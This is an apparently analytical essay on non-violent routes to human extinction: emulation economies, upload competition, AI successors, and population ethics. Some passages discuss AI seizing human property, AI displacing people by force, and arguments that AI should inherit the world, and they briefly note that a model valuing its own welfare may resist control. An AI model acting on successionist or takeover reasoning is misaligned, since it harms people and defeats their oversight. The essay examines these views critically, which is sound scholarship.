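Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) uses contract lawyers as an example. While lawyers earn $100,000 a year, an investor can lend a new digital copy of one the money for its hardware and expect quick repayment. The lawyer agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. Each copy adds competition, so wages fall until making another is no longer profitable. If clients spend $100 billion a year on contracts regardless of price, they can employ a million lawyers at $100,000 or 50 million at $2,000. If the number of copies doubled every month, one emulation would become 50 million in just over two years. Even if most lawyers refused to be copied, a few willing ones would be enough to cause this.

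Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of running an emulation once 1,000 people have been scanned. Most emulations would be copies of the thousand humans best suited to the work. An average lawyer who uploaded to save her career would compete with millions of copies of a better lawyer, and might find no work at all. Her living costs would be lower, though. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so if $2,000 buys a year at human speed, $20 buys a year at a hundredth of that speed. In Hanson's scenario, poor people would have more reason to upload for the low living costs than for the jobs.

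### What happens to people who stay biological

Factories could make emulations as fast as they make machines, so Hanson expects the economy to double about every month, or grow 4,096-fold in a year. He bases this on how quickly factories can reproduce their own mass and on the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. The economist Bryan Caplan, debating him on Econlib (2016), says that even if emulations arrive, one in a million is a generous estimate of the chance of such growth, because something as simple as zoning could hold it back. Hanson replies that the same argument would have ruled out the earlier jumps. Caplan's argument is stronger, since an economy that doubles every month has to overcome a new set of obstacles every month. But wages would still fall if the economy doubled only every few years, provided hardware was cheap.

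Biological humans would earn no wages. According to the *Introduction* to Hanson's book, most would live far from the emulations' cities, comfortably retired on their investments. They would get richer while owning a shrinking share of the world's wealth. For example, if their wealth doubled every 40 days and the economy every 30, after a year they would be about 560 times richer but would own only 12% of the total. They would also be a small minority, with 8 billion people among perhaps trillions of emulations.

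This assumes they have investments, and much of the world's population has almost none. Hanson advises people to diversify away from wages before the change comes, and suggests that governments tax emulations and compensate the losers. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) likewise expect automation to destroy wages while making most people much better off, partly through investment income. They published this through a company that works on automation, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

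Even rich humans would depend on emulations respecting their property. Hanson calls this "a reasonable hope". Societies today don't rob their retirees, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on. Caplan objects that emulations would think so fast that many generations would pass in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculates, the chance per human year would be around 40%, which implies about 100 generations a year. At the speed Hanson considers typical, a thousand times human speed, a year would contain about 40 generations of 25 years, lowering the yearly risk to 18%. The risk over ten years would still be 87%.

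Caplan made up the 0.5% figure, and the true one could be far lower. Hanson replied that he had never offered more than a hope. He expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two of human time, and says he can predict little about what follows.

Guive Assadi, a researcher who has written about competition and AI, is more confident. In *The case for AI property rights* and AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AI systems with property of their own would not rob humans, because each would fear being robbed next. That fear arises only if the victims seem similar enough to everyone else. European settlers took land from indigenous peoples for centuries without making one another's farms insecure. In 1994 Hanson warned that violence is more common between separated groups, and recommended that emulations live and work among humans. The world in his book is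 close to the opposite, with humans living far from the cities and a thousand times more slowly than emulations.

### How selection could remove play, art and consciousness

Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that evolution among competing emulations could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating everything we care about.

The argument starts from the premise that some minds would multiply faster than others. Emulations that earn more than they cost can pay for more copies, and the copies inherit their habits. Selection would begin with the choice of whom to scan. In another Econlib post, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, people who have hardly any personal life and are content to serve.

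Next, selection would favour emulations that spend more of their time working. Suppose half of them work constantly and double in number every month, while the other half spend a little time on music and games and grow by 90% a month. The second group would make up 14% of the population after three years and 0.2% after ten. Humans may have evolved art and humour partly to show off their intelligence and health. Emulations would not need them to demonstrate intelligence if employers could inspect their minds directly.

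Competition could finally eliminate consciousness too. An emulation might find it cheaper to rent a specialised program for arithmetic than to do sums itself, then rent others for language, planning and negotiation. Eventually it might consist entirely of rented programs that feel nothing, either individually or together. The economy could still build cities and make discoveries without any conscious beings to enjoy them.

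Each of these steps could fail. Play may improve work enough to make up for the time it takes, because rested and curious minds often have better ideas. Hanson expects emulations to keep most human capacities, since brains are too complex to rearrange safely, though they might become less inclined towards art, sex or parenting. He also thinks productive people tend to be happier. It is therefore plausible that emulations would lose some play, but not that they would lose all enjoyment.

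For competition to also eliminate consciousness, unconscious minds must be able to do everything the economy needs, and do it more cheaply. If consciousness comes with any sufficiently flexible intelligence, selection can't remove it without making minds worse at their jobs. Nobody knows whether it does. Humans evolved consciousness, which is weak evidence that it is useful, but it might be useful only in brains built like ours. Bostrom's outcome is therefore possible, but his argument doesn't show that it is likely.

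The competition also has to last and leave no one with spare resources. An emulation that owned its hardware and had secure savings could play all day and still survive, even if its share of the population fell.

### Three ways to stop the competition

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a defensive advantage so great that a group could ignore its competitors. If competition is bound to prevail when all three are missing, then

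P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 80%, 70% and 70% would have to accept at least a 39% chance of an evolutionary future, setting aside earlier extinction or an AI takeover. Assadi gives no such figures. They are meant to show how confident someone must be that at least one condition fails in order to dismiss the danger.

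There is no sign of a world government forming. The International Atomic Energy Agency, one of Assadi's examples of global governance, can withhold help from a country that seeks nuclear weapons but can't force it to stop. A world government could also become a tyranny, and Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a tyranny with no rivals might never fall.

Countries have coordinated to limit technologies before. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and many have similar rules on human cloning. But those agreements cost little compared with giving up an economy that doubles every month. Hanson thinks limits on copying would need strong global surveillance, which would be hard to manage. Large-scale copying may be easier to detect than he suggests, because his emulations live in cities whose cooling systems draw in rivers of iced water and send hot air up into tall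 clouds. Governments would find such a city but might not agree to close it, especially if each feared that a rival would build another.

Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands had the defensive advantage Assadi describes until ships could reach them. Nuclear weapons give some states part of that advantage today. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its weapons make it hard to ignore. A nuclear-armed country that banned uploading might hold out for a while, but perhaps not against an economy thousands of times larger that had learned to block missiles. Assadi also mentions that the expansion of the universe will eventually put distant groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, but that won't happen for tens of billions of years, which is too late to protect such a country.

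### If AI gets there first

Hanson's model assumes that emulations arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human-level ability. As of late 2026, that looks very unlikely. Other AI already does skilled work in programming and mathematics, while neuroscientists typically expect the first human emulation to be about a century away.

In an older post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that emulations could still compete with AI. AI gains on people partly because its hardware keeps improving while brains stay the same. Emulations would run on the same hardware as AI, so they could take back jobs that humans had lost. He thought ordinary software could match brains at what they do best only with unrealistically large investments. He also put the chance that his book would be a useful guide at 80%, having earlier put it at 5% or more. But his argument holds only if AI remains worse than brains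 at many tasks until emulations exist. If emulations take anything like a century to arrive, AI will probably have no such weaknesses left. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also quotes a passage in which Hanson allows that the next era of growth may come from "more alien forms" of AI.

The same argument about wages applies to AI, because developers can copy a trained model too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge undertaking. If AI workers multiply much faster than railways and other physical capital, each extra worker adds less output and wages fall. Humans could therefore lose their wages long before uploading is possible.

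If AI outperformed emulations, nobody could upload to get a job. People without property might still upload because electricity for a slow emulation would cost less than food and a home. But a society that wanted only their labour would have no reason to pay for the scan.

### Consent when the alternative is poverty

Poverty can make uploading a sensible choice without making it safer. Suppose someone has 40 good years left and a 40% chance of surviving the scan. She would need 100 good years as an emulation for uploading to be worth the risk. If poverty cuts her remaining good years to five, she would need only 12.5. She may understand the risk and choose well, but she is accepting a 60% chance of death because poverty has made her life so unpleasant.

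English villagers faced a milder version of this choice in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Parliament passed thousands of acts that turned common land into private fields, and many families lost the right to graze a cow or gather firewood. Some moved to factory towns because they could no longer live as they had, and others because the towns paid better. The second group chose more freely, even if both did the same work. A worker who hated the mill could try to go home, and those who stayed could raise children in town. A destructive scan leaves no body to return to, and if everyone is scanned, no more human children will be born.

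The hunter-gatherers whom farmers displaced are a closer comparison. According to Assadi, they had to migrate, die or take up farming. Few people would say that those who took up farming consented to the end of foraging, because they were accepting the best option left after other people had taken their land.

The clinic need not be doing anything wrong, since closing it would take an option from the poor and give them nothing in return. The responsibility lies with whoever made their alternative so bad or could have improved it. Someone who signs the clinic's form to avoid going hungry has agreed only that uploading is better than hunger. An income of $20,000 a year would give them a real alternative, and in Hanson's world it would be cheap to provide. Giving it to 8.2 billion people would cost $164 trillion, which is more than the whole world produces now but about 16% of an economy ten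 times larger and 0.04% of one that had doubled every month for a year.

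## Handing the future to AI successors

Even if everyone could afford to stay biological, people might decide that AI systems deserved the future more than their own children did. If these systems came to live better lives than people do, people might stop having children and leave the world to them. Unlike emulations, the AI systems would not be copies of people, so nobody could hope to survive as one of them. Whether this outcome would be bad depends largely on what the systems were like.

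### From Moravec to the "worthy successor"

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the idea well known with his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *Robot* (1999) he called intelligent machines "children of our minds", because they would grow from us and learn our skills. In an exchange quoted by Elon University, an interviewer suggested that such machines would bring about our demise, and Moravec replied that they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Unlike human children, however, robots would not continue the species.

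Moravec's detailed plan, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), was gentler than this suggests. Robots do all the work, and taxes on robot companies pay everyone a pension, eventually from birth. He calls this the "long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Robots get no vote. People who want to become machines must give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth, with a severance payment to set them up in space. Superintelligence then grows among the asteroids while biological humans keep Earth.

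This plan doesn't require people to stop having children. The danger comes from the beings in space, which compete so fiercely that slower ones are likely to be eaten. Moravec relies on law-abiding robot companies to defend Earth, but he also expects companies that lose touch with Earth to rewrite their built-in laws.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks succession to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument for this in September 2025: no government or consensus controls the whole world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

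Even if all four steps are right, they show only that humans will lose power, not that they will die out. Chimpanzees lost control of their future to humans long ago and still exist, though in shrinking forests. The change could also be bad even if it is inevitable. Sutton accepts that some outcomes would be bad, but he encourages people to be proud, because he sees designed minds as the latest great stage of the universe after stars, planets and life. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard AI systems as our offspring. Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, so kinship is no reason to feel comfortable about who takes over.

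Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary. His other statements are harder to reconcile with that. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AI may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take decades to develop and to be an "unalloyed good". In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again calls AI the inevitable next step and says people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

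Unlike Sutton, the AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella sets a condition for AI successors. Torres reports that he wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec had used in 1994. Faggella means a mind so capable and morally valuable that "you would gladly prefer" it to humanity as the ruler of the world. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the subject in a San Francisco mansion, and by his account researchers from all the top Western AI companies came. His standard is better than welcoming any successor, because an AI can fail to meet it. But the "you" in his definition might be a single developer who would gladly prefer the AI when billions of other people would not.

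### Heirs by default, by choice and by force

AI could come after humans in three ways, and enthusiasm for successors often blurs them.

AI systems could outlive a humanity that dwindled for other reasons, such as low birth rates. In that case, nobody would have decided against having children to make way for AI. If people could no longer prevent extinction, they would only have to decide whether a world with AI systems was better than an empty one.

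People could instead have no children because they have chosen AI as their heir. A few may already think this way. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Torres quotes, says he has met people working in AI who don't want a "bio baby" because it might attach them to the biological world. Even if everyone freely made this choice and lived well, a further-loss theorist would still ask whether the machines were good enough to make up for the loss.

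AI could also displace people against their will, by killing them, sterilising them or taking what they need to live. This would be wrong however good the successors were, just as it would be wrong for a happier family to throw you out of your house because they would enjoy it more.

The second way can turn into the third. Someone who agrees at 25 to leave the world to machines may want a child at 35, and by then the machines may own the land and see no reason to give it back.

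### Shiller's argument

The most careful case for choosing AI as humanity's heir comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which appeared in the journal Bioethics in 2017. The argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant ability that humans have, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. They will be able to leave out human flaws, so these minds could live much better lives than we do.
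3. Resources are limited, and artificial lives would make better use of them.
4. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. Letting humanity end need not cost living people very much.

Shiller concludes that we should "engineer our extinction" so that resources can go to artificial beings instead. He rules out force and suicide. He suggests that each generation could have artificial children in place of biological ones, or that humanity could shrink gradually. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do as a species. He leaves open whether it is a duty, and says that people may keep a right to have natural children. He also allows that readers who find the conclusion absurd could treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises.

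### Would artificial lives be better?

Shiller assumes the first premise but sketches a reason for it. If engineers combined artificial neurons into the right structures, the result would act as we do, and it would be hard to deny that it felt something. This argument resembles Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement. It supports the premise for machines that do everything a brain does, but much less for machines that work differently. *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AI systems have nothing like them. This doesn't show that AI feels nothing, since brain waves might be a side effect, but an AI could equal humans at every task without being an heir of the kind Shiller has in mind.

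The risk matters because people might never find out. Let p be the probability that the successors are conscious and v the value of their future if they are, counting the human future as 1. Someone who cares only about expected value should prefer replacement when

p × v > 1.

If p is 50% and v is 3, replacement has an expected value of 1.5, so this person would accept an even chance of a universe in which nobody feels anything. Keeping humans on a tenth of the resources would lower the expected value only to 1.45, and would guarantee that some conscious beings remained. Those humans could take back the rest if the machines turned out not to be conscious and didn't resist. Doubt about consciousness is therefore a good reason to keep some humans, even for someone who expects artificial lives to be three times as good.

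On the second premise, Shiller points out that evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy. We age, want things we can't have, and are cruel to one another. Some people reply that struggle and imperfection give life its depth. Shiller agrees that some obstacles make life better, but he doubts that humans happen to have the right amount of misery. Designers could give artificial beings whatever flaws were good for them, including gambling problems and neurotic insecurities about love.

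That is a good answer about what designers could do, but they might not do it. Companies build AI systems to do useful work, so competition might favour useful minds over happy ones, much as evolution favoured survival. Moravec saw little reason for qualms about keeping superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. But if humans died out, a world of such servants would not be the utopia Shiller describes, even if they were content.

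Technology might also remove the flaws from humans. Shiller replies that designing a mind from scratch is easier than repairing humans, whose bodies and brains did not evolve to be easy to repair. He may be right about human engineers, but an AI that could design ideal lives might also be able to cure ageing. His better reply is that even perfected humans would need food and space, so they would use far more resources than machines.

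### Does anyone need the room?

Shiller's third premise is strongest if machines and people must share one planet. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A machine civilisation that used the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth to humans, which is roughly the division Moravec proposed.

On the total view, even that small share of sunlight could be worth taking. If an artificial life needs a thousandth of the energy of a human one, the sunlight that supports 10 billion people could support 10 trillion artificial minds. But if machines were already using the rest of the Sun's light, this would increase their population by less than a billionth. Under Shiller's principle, we should make sacrifices when we can *greatly* improve the future, and it is hard to call such a small increase a great improvement.

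Shiller answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do, by saying that designers could make artificial beings far more varied than people are. But he concedes that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities anyway, so his argument supports a much smaller humanity better than it supports extinction.

### What we owe to future generations

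The fourth premise needs more defence than it may seem to, because our choices affect which people will be born. If we burn less coal, different couples will meet and different children will exist a century from now. If we don't, the people born into the hotter world can't complain that we harmed them, provided their lives are worth living, because otherwise they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

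Most people think it is wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain. Shiller infers that we should not make future generations much worse off for our own benefit, even when doing so changes which people will exist. He then argues that we must also have reason to make future generations better off. When no particular person gains or loses, it is hard to explain why lowering well-being should matter but raising it should not. Nearly every large policy also has some bad effects in the far future, so if benefits counted for nothing, almost no large policy would be permissible.

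But the same principle has an ugly consequence for humans: if children in one country could expect much happier lives than children in another, the people of the second country would have a reason to stop having children and leave their land to the first. Shiller could reply that it would be better to help the unhappier country directly, but he can't rely on this if helping its people costs more than replacing them. Most people would reject the replacement however the costs compared. We can want future people to live well without thinking the world should go to whoever would enjoy it most.

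Some person-affecting views would also block the argument. On these views, artificial beings who never exist lose nothing, so their possible happiness gives us no reason to make way for them. Shiller makes the fair point that few people accept the extreme view that we owe little to future generations. But a couple can believe they owe any child they have a good start in life without believing they should remain childless so that someone happier can exist.

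### The cost to the living

Shiller thinks the last humans need not feel despair or loneliness, because they would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that such offspring could make human lives more meaningful. One of his reasons builds on the idea behind Scheffler's infertile world. If novelists and scientists need someone to come after them, artificial readers and researchers might fill that role.

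AI successors would not console everyone. A couple who long for a baby may not want a machine, even a delightful one, and someone who hopes that Welsh will survive may want Welsh families to speak it. Shiller would let such people have children. These holdouts would probably keep humanity going, as they would if a superintelligence relied on persuasion.

### What the successors would do with the future

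A being can deserve moral concern and still want terrible things. This matters when deciding whether to hand the world over to AI, because even a happy, conscious AI could fill the galaxy with things that have no value.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Value Is Fragile* (2009) that human values have many parts and that leaving one out could ruin the future. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find its best experience and repeat it forever. On this view, an AI whose makers failed to give it good values would most likely create a future we would find worthless.

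*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that this pessimism often comes from a stereotype of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects even unaligned AI systems to be conscious and to share many human social and moral concepts. He would give them some control over the future, just as he would with human children who didn't share his exact values.

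Systems trained on human writing seem likely to understand human morality, but they may not act on it, just as a swindler understands honesty and still deceives people. Barnett's comparison with children also assumes much of what is in dispute, because children inherit human emotions and AI systems may not.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, suggested in 2018 that AI might resemble a company as much as a child. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising its own odd version of profit. But he didn't think all unaligned AI would be worthless. He guessed that letting it flourish on its own terms might recover 25% of the value that people would lose by failing to align it, though he said more thought could move that figure to zero or above 90%.

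Christiano therefore treated a good successor as a fallback. If people first built an AI that did what they wanted, they could still hand over the world later, once they understood the choice better, whereas they might be unable to reverse a handover made now. Someone who accepts all of Shiller's premises has the same reason to wait, because a century's delay would be much less bad than a permanent mistake.

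*Should The Future Be Human?* suggests several things to look for in AI successors besides consciousness. One is whether they would be distinct individuals, since a million copies of a model might work more like a hive than a group of separate people. Another is whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. An AI whose only goal was making paperclips would still study physics, because that would help it make them, but it might have no use for music. People could easily be fooled about some of these traits, since today's AI systems already write poems on request.

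### Taking our own side

Many people would object to being replaced by AI even if the successors passed every test. *Why I am not a successionist* prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread to other planets, even if that future comes more slowly and contains less well-being. The author would accept a worthy AI successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but would not choose one because it was "better".

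Barnett says that putting human values above AI values is largely arbitrary. *A reflection on the posts I have written* likewise argues that treating AI systems differently from people requires a specific ethical reason beyond the fact that AI runs on silicon. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own race or sex.

Bernard Williams had already answered this comparison with racism in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He observed that racists rarely think skin colour is a sufficient reason by itself, so they invent false claims about intelligence or character. But people do accept "She's a human being" as a reason to help a stranger, and it needs no false claim to support it. Williams also denied that there is a point of view of the universe, the one Sutton asks people to take, from which someone could rank humans against other creatures.

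Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who might conclude that the world would be better off without us. He thought the proper response to a person who agreed with them would be to ask which side that person was on. This convincingly defends people who resist being replaced, but it is less convincing as an argument that nobody should ever step aside, because concern for the happiness of other creatures is also part of the human point of view. Shiller's argument appeals to that concern.

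A person may feel strong loyalty to the people now alive but very little to *Homo sapiens* as a species. If AI could greatly improve the lives of everyone now living, that person might welcome it even if no more humans were born.

G. A. Cohen offered a defence of humanity that doesn't depend on loyalty. In "Rescuing Conservatism" he argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with slightly better ones. He described a pencil eraser he had owned for decades and would hate to lose, even in exchange for an identical one. Someone who cared only about the amount of value in the world would destroy a good painting whenever that made room for a slightly better one, and most people find this repellent.

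People alive today will die whether or not AI replaces humanity, so Cohen's argument would protect the species and its ways of life. Like Frick's argument, it gives no reason to want a large population. Cohen also didn't think that preserving existing value always outweighs creating something better. If artificial lives were only a little better than ours, his argument would be enough to reject replacement, but a future with a thousand times as much joy would be harder to turn down.

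### Moral status in late 2026

Nobody has shown that any present AI system is conscious, and the companies that build them disagree about how to act in the meantime. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, but in October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. The ban took effect in November and applies only to extreme cases.

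Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In December 2026 TechSpot reported that he had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". His reason is that a model trained to treat its own welfare as important will be very hard to control. This is a serious practical worry, but it isn't evidence about whether the model can suffer.

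Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if AI systems merit moral consideration, it would be extremely difficult to avoid both failing to control a threatening system and mistreating one that deserved better. The problem is especially serious for a planned successor. Its makers would want to test it thoroughly and correct its values before giving it control of the world, but the better it suited the role, the more those tests and corrections might wrong it.

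Moral status would not entitle AI systems to replace us. If they can suffer, people should not torment them and perhaps should not own them. Human children have full moral status, and nobody concludes from this that their parents ought to disappear.

### Is this a pro-extinction view?

Torres says it is, and names Shiller, Faggella, Yudkowsky and the Google co-founder Larry Page among those who hold it. Page believes that digital life is the next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free.

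The label fits Shiller, who explicitly recommends extinction, but it fits Yudkowsky poorly. In the passage Torres quotes, Yudkowsky says he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to bring about superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He is answering a hypothetical question, and someone who gives that answer can consistently oppose every existing AI project. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* similarly questions whether “TESCREAL”, an acronym that Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for a loose group of Silicon Valley beliefs, is an informative label.

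It is also unclear how many people hold the view. Torres considers it close to the mainstream because powerful people in Silicon Valley accept it. Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks few people hold it but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". Both are impressions, and good surveys of how many AI developers would accept replacement are hard to find.

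Torres's charge is more persuasive about what would happen in practice. Shiller's proposal depends on the successors having excellent lives, the last human generation living comfortably and nobody being coerced. A company racing its rivals to build superintelligence has little reason to check whether these conditions hold, and the rest of humanity has not agreed to the project. If the company's leaders believe that AI deserves to inherit the world, they may worry less about losing control of the AI they build.

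The positions differ on what should happen to people who refuse to hand the future to AI. Moravec would leave them the Earth, and Shiller would let them have children. Anyone who would give the machines the Earth too is no longer offering people a choice about who succeeds them.

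## How the cases compare with a massacre

If an AI killed everyone, people would have no say in how humanity ended or in who came next. Some of the endings without killing would also give them no say, and universal uploading might end as many lives. The table compares a massacre with the eight cases.

| Case | Early deaths | Suffering | Consent | What follows | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
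| AI massacre | Everyone | Almost none to extreme | None | The AI | No |
| Low birth rates | Nobody | Little until the last generations | To one's own family size, not to extinction | Machines or nothing | For centuries |
| AI companions | Nobody | Regret among those who wanted a family | Doubtful if a company shaped the wish | Machines | While enough people can have children |
| Economy without people | Some, if people go hungry | Poverty and unwanted childlessness | Little | An AI economy | Until people lose their money and votes |
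| Anti-natalist superintelligence | Nobody | Little after persuasion, much after sterilisation | Full, doubtful or none, depending on the method | The superintelligence | About 50 years after persuasion; perhaps never after sterilisation |
| Universal infertility | Nobody | Despair, and loneliness at the end | None | Machines or nothing | Only with a cure |
| Universal uploading | Nobody or everyone | Little | Given, perhaps on a false belief | Emulations | Hardly, once the bodies are gone |
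| Competition to upload | Nobody or everyone | Poverty before, perhaps overwork after | Under pressure | Emulations, perhaps without play or consciousness | Hardly |
| AI successors | Nobody, if voluntary | Little for those who agree | Only from those who agree | AI, perhaps with better lives than ours | Until the AI controls the land |

The massacre isn't the worst case in every respect. An AI could kill everyone in their sleep, whereas people who lost their incomes might spend decades poor and childless against their will.

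Universal infertility is the case most like the massacre. Nobody agrees to either, people probably can't undo either, and either could leave only machines behind. The main difference is that infertility cuts no life short, so anyone who thinks the massacre is far worse must give a lot of weight to early death. A world in which everyone freely decides not to have children differs from the infertile world mainly in that people consent to it and, for about half a century, could still reverse it.

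### Counting the years

The people alive today have about 45 years left on average. Killing all of them would destroy

8.2 billion × 45 years ≈ 370 billion years of life.

Universal infertility would destroy none of those years. But on the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, both endings lose everyone who would have been born later. Bostrom estimates in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there could be at least 10¹⁶ more human lives. At about a century each, those lives would total at least 10¹⁸ years. The 370 billion years that the massacre takes from the living are less than a millionth of that.

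A slow decline adds some lives before the end. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is 71% the size of the one before, so all later generations together amount to

0.71 + 0.71² + 0.71³ + … ≈ 2.5

times the present one. If we count everyone now alive as the present generation, that is about 20 billion more people. Geruso and Spears get a similar number from a detailed projection.

| Ending | Years taken from people now alive | Future lives lost, out of 10¹⁶ |
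|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 370 billion | All |
| Everyone uploads now, with a 40% chance of surviving | 220 billion (expected) | All the biological ones |
| Everyone becomes infertile | 0 | All |
| Fertility stays at 1.5 until nobody is left | 0 | All but 20 billion |

Twenty billion lives are two millionths of 10¹⁶. So on the total view, if the future would have been long and good and nothing valuable replaces humanity, these four endings are almost equally bad, with the massacre the worst by a tiny margin.

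Most people will find that hard to believe. A defender of the total view can reply that the view ranks outcomes and doesn't judge how wrongly someone acted. An AI company that recklessly caused a massacre would wrong 8.2 billion people, whereas couples who chose to have no children might wrong nobody, even if the two futures were about equally empty.

### Parfit's three outcomes and Sidgwick's crime

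To show the size of this loss, Derek Parfit compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons*: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills 100%. He thought most people would say that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit believed that the second difference was "very much greater". His reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could last for another billion years.

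Today the first war would leave 82 million survivors. If we count only the years of life lost by people already alive, the step from peace to 99% killed would be 99 times as bad as the step from 99% to 100%. If we also count the 10¹⁸ years of future life, and assume that the survivors would eventually rebuild, the second step would be more than two million times as bad as the first. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about whether those future lives count.

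Adding up happiness is only one way to reach Parfit's conclusion. He also discussed the view that the sciences, the arts and moral progress matter most, and that their greatest achievements are still to come. On that view, a small humanity might be nearly as good as a large one, as it is for Frick. A slow decline that left centuries for further discoveries would also be much better than sudden infertility.

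Long before Parfit, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) applied the same reasoning in *The Methods of Ethics* to an ending without killing. He wrote that if everyone refused to have children, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. Taken literally, this isn't quite right, because killing everyone would lose the same future and also the 370 billion years of life that people now alive have left. Sidgwick also noted that his claim depends on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals.

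Sidgwick thought that one person could choose celibacy without committing a small part of this crime, because there is no fear that everyone will do the same. He added that it is safe to say so openly, because the wish to marry is natural and doesn't weaken when people learn that celibacy is permitted. Lying is different, because people would become less honest if everyone accepted that lying was fine.

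That argument was stronger in Sidgwick's time, when people thought the tendency to have children was, if anything, too strong. Now people can marry and have no children, and AI companions might satisfy some of the desire that used to lead people to marry. If the population became dangerously small, a utilitarian could no longer excuse every childless person by saying that others would have enough children. But more than 8 billion people are alive and the number is still growing, so that point is very far off.

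### Narveson and the people who never exist

Others deny that the unborn lives are a loss. Jan Narveson argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) that we have a duty to make people happy but not to create happy people. He imagined a king who tells his subjects that their happiness will rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the country. The average does rise, but none of the original subjects is any happier. Narveson thought people make the same mistake when they say a happy child increases the general happiness, since the child did not exist before and so has not become happier.

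Narveson compared parents' duties with the duty to keep promises. We have a duty to keep the promises we make, but no duty to make as many as possible so that we can keep them. Likewise, parents have duties to their children but no duty to have children in order to fulfil them. But he thought it wrong to have a child who would be miserable, because there would then be a real person whose suffering the parents could have prevented. Apart from effects on existing people, he saw no moral reason to prefer a universe with people to one without.

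The story of the king is weaker than it looks because the Martians were already happy. Moving a border adds no happiness to the universe, whereas the birth of a happy child does. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe with two million happy beings to one with only a million, and Narveson replied that this was a matter of taste. Someone who finds the larger universe better has no reason to accept that reply unless they already agree that something has value only if it is good for someone who would exist anyway.

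If Narveson is right, we can rank the endings by what happens to the living. The massacre is the worst, with 370 billion years of life lost, and an immediate universal upload comes next if the chance of surviving it is 40%. Universal infertility would shorten no one's life, but if it made everyone's remaining years 10% worse, the harm would equal about 37 billion lost years, a tenth of the massacre's. If everyone chose childlessness and lived well, there would be no loss.

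A case by the philosopher Jonathan Glover pushes this view further. Everyone alive can take a pill that makes their life as good as it could be but leaves them infertile. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, gives it illustrative numbers:

| | Well-being if people stay fertile | Well-being if everyone takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Each person now alive | 8 | 10 |
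| Each future person | 10 | No such people |

Jeff McMahan, whose view Roberts examines, thinks that taking the pill would make things worse even though every living person would benefit. He infers that people who could have had good lives matter for their own sakes. He also argues that if a child's future misery is a reason against creating it, a child's future happiness should likewise be a reason in favour.

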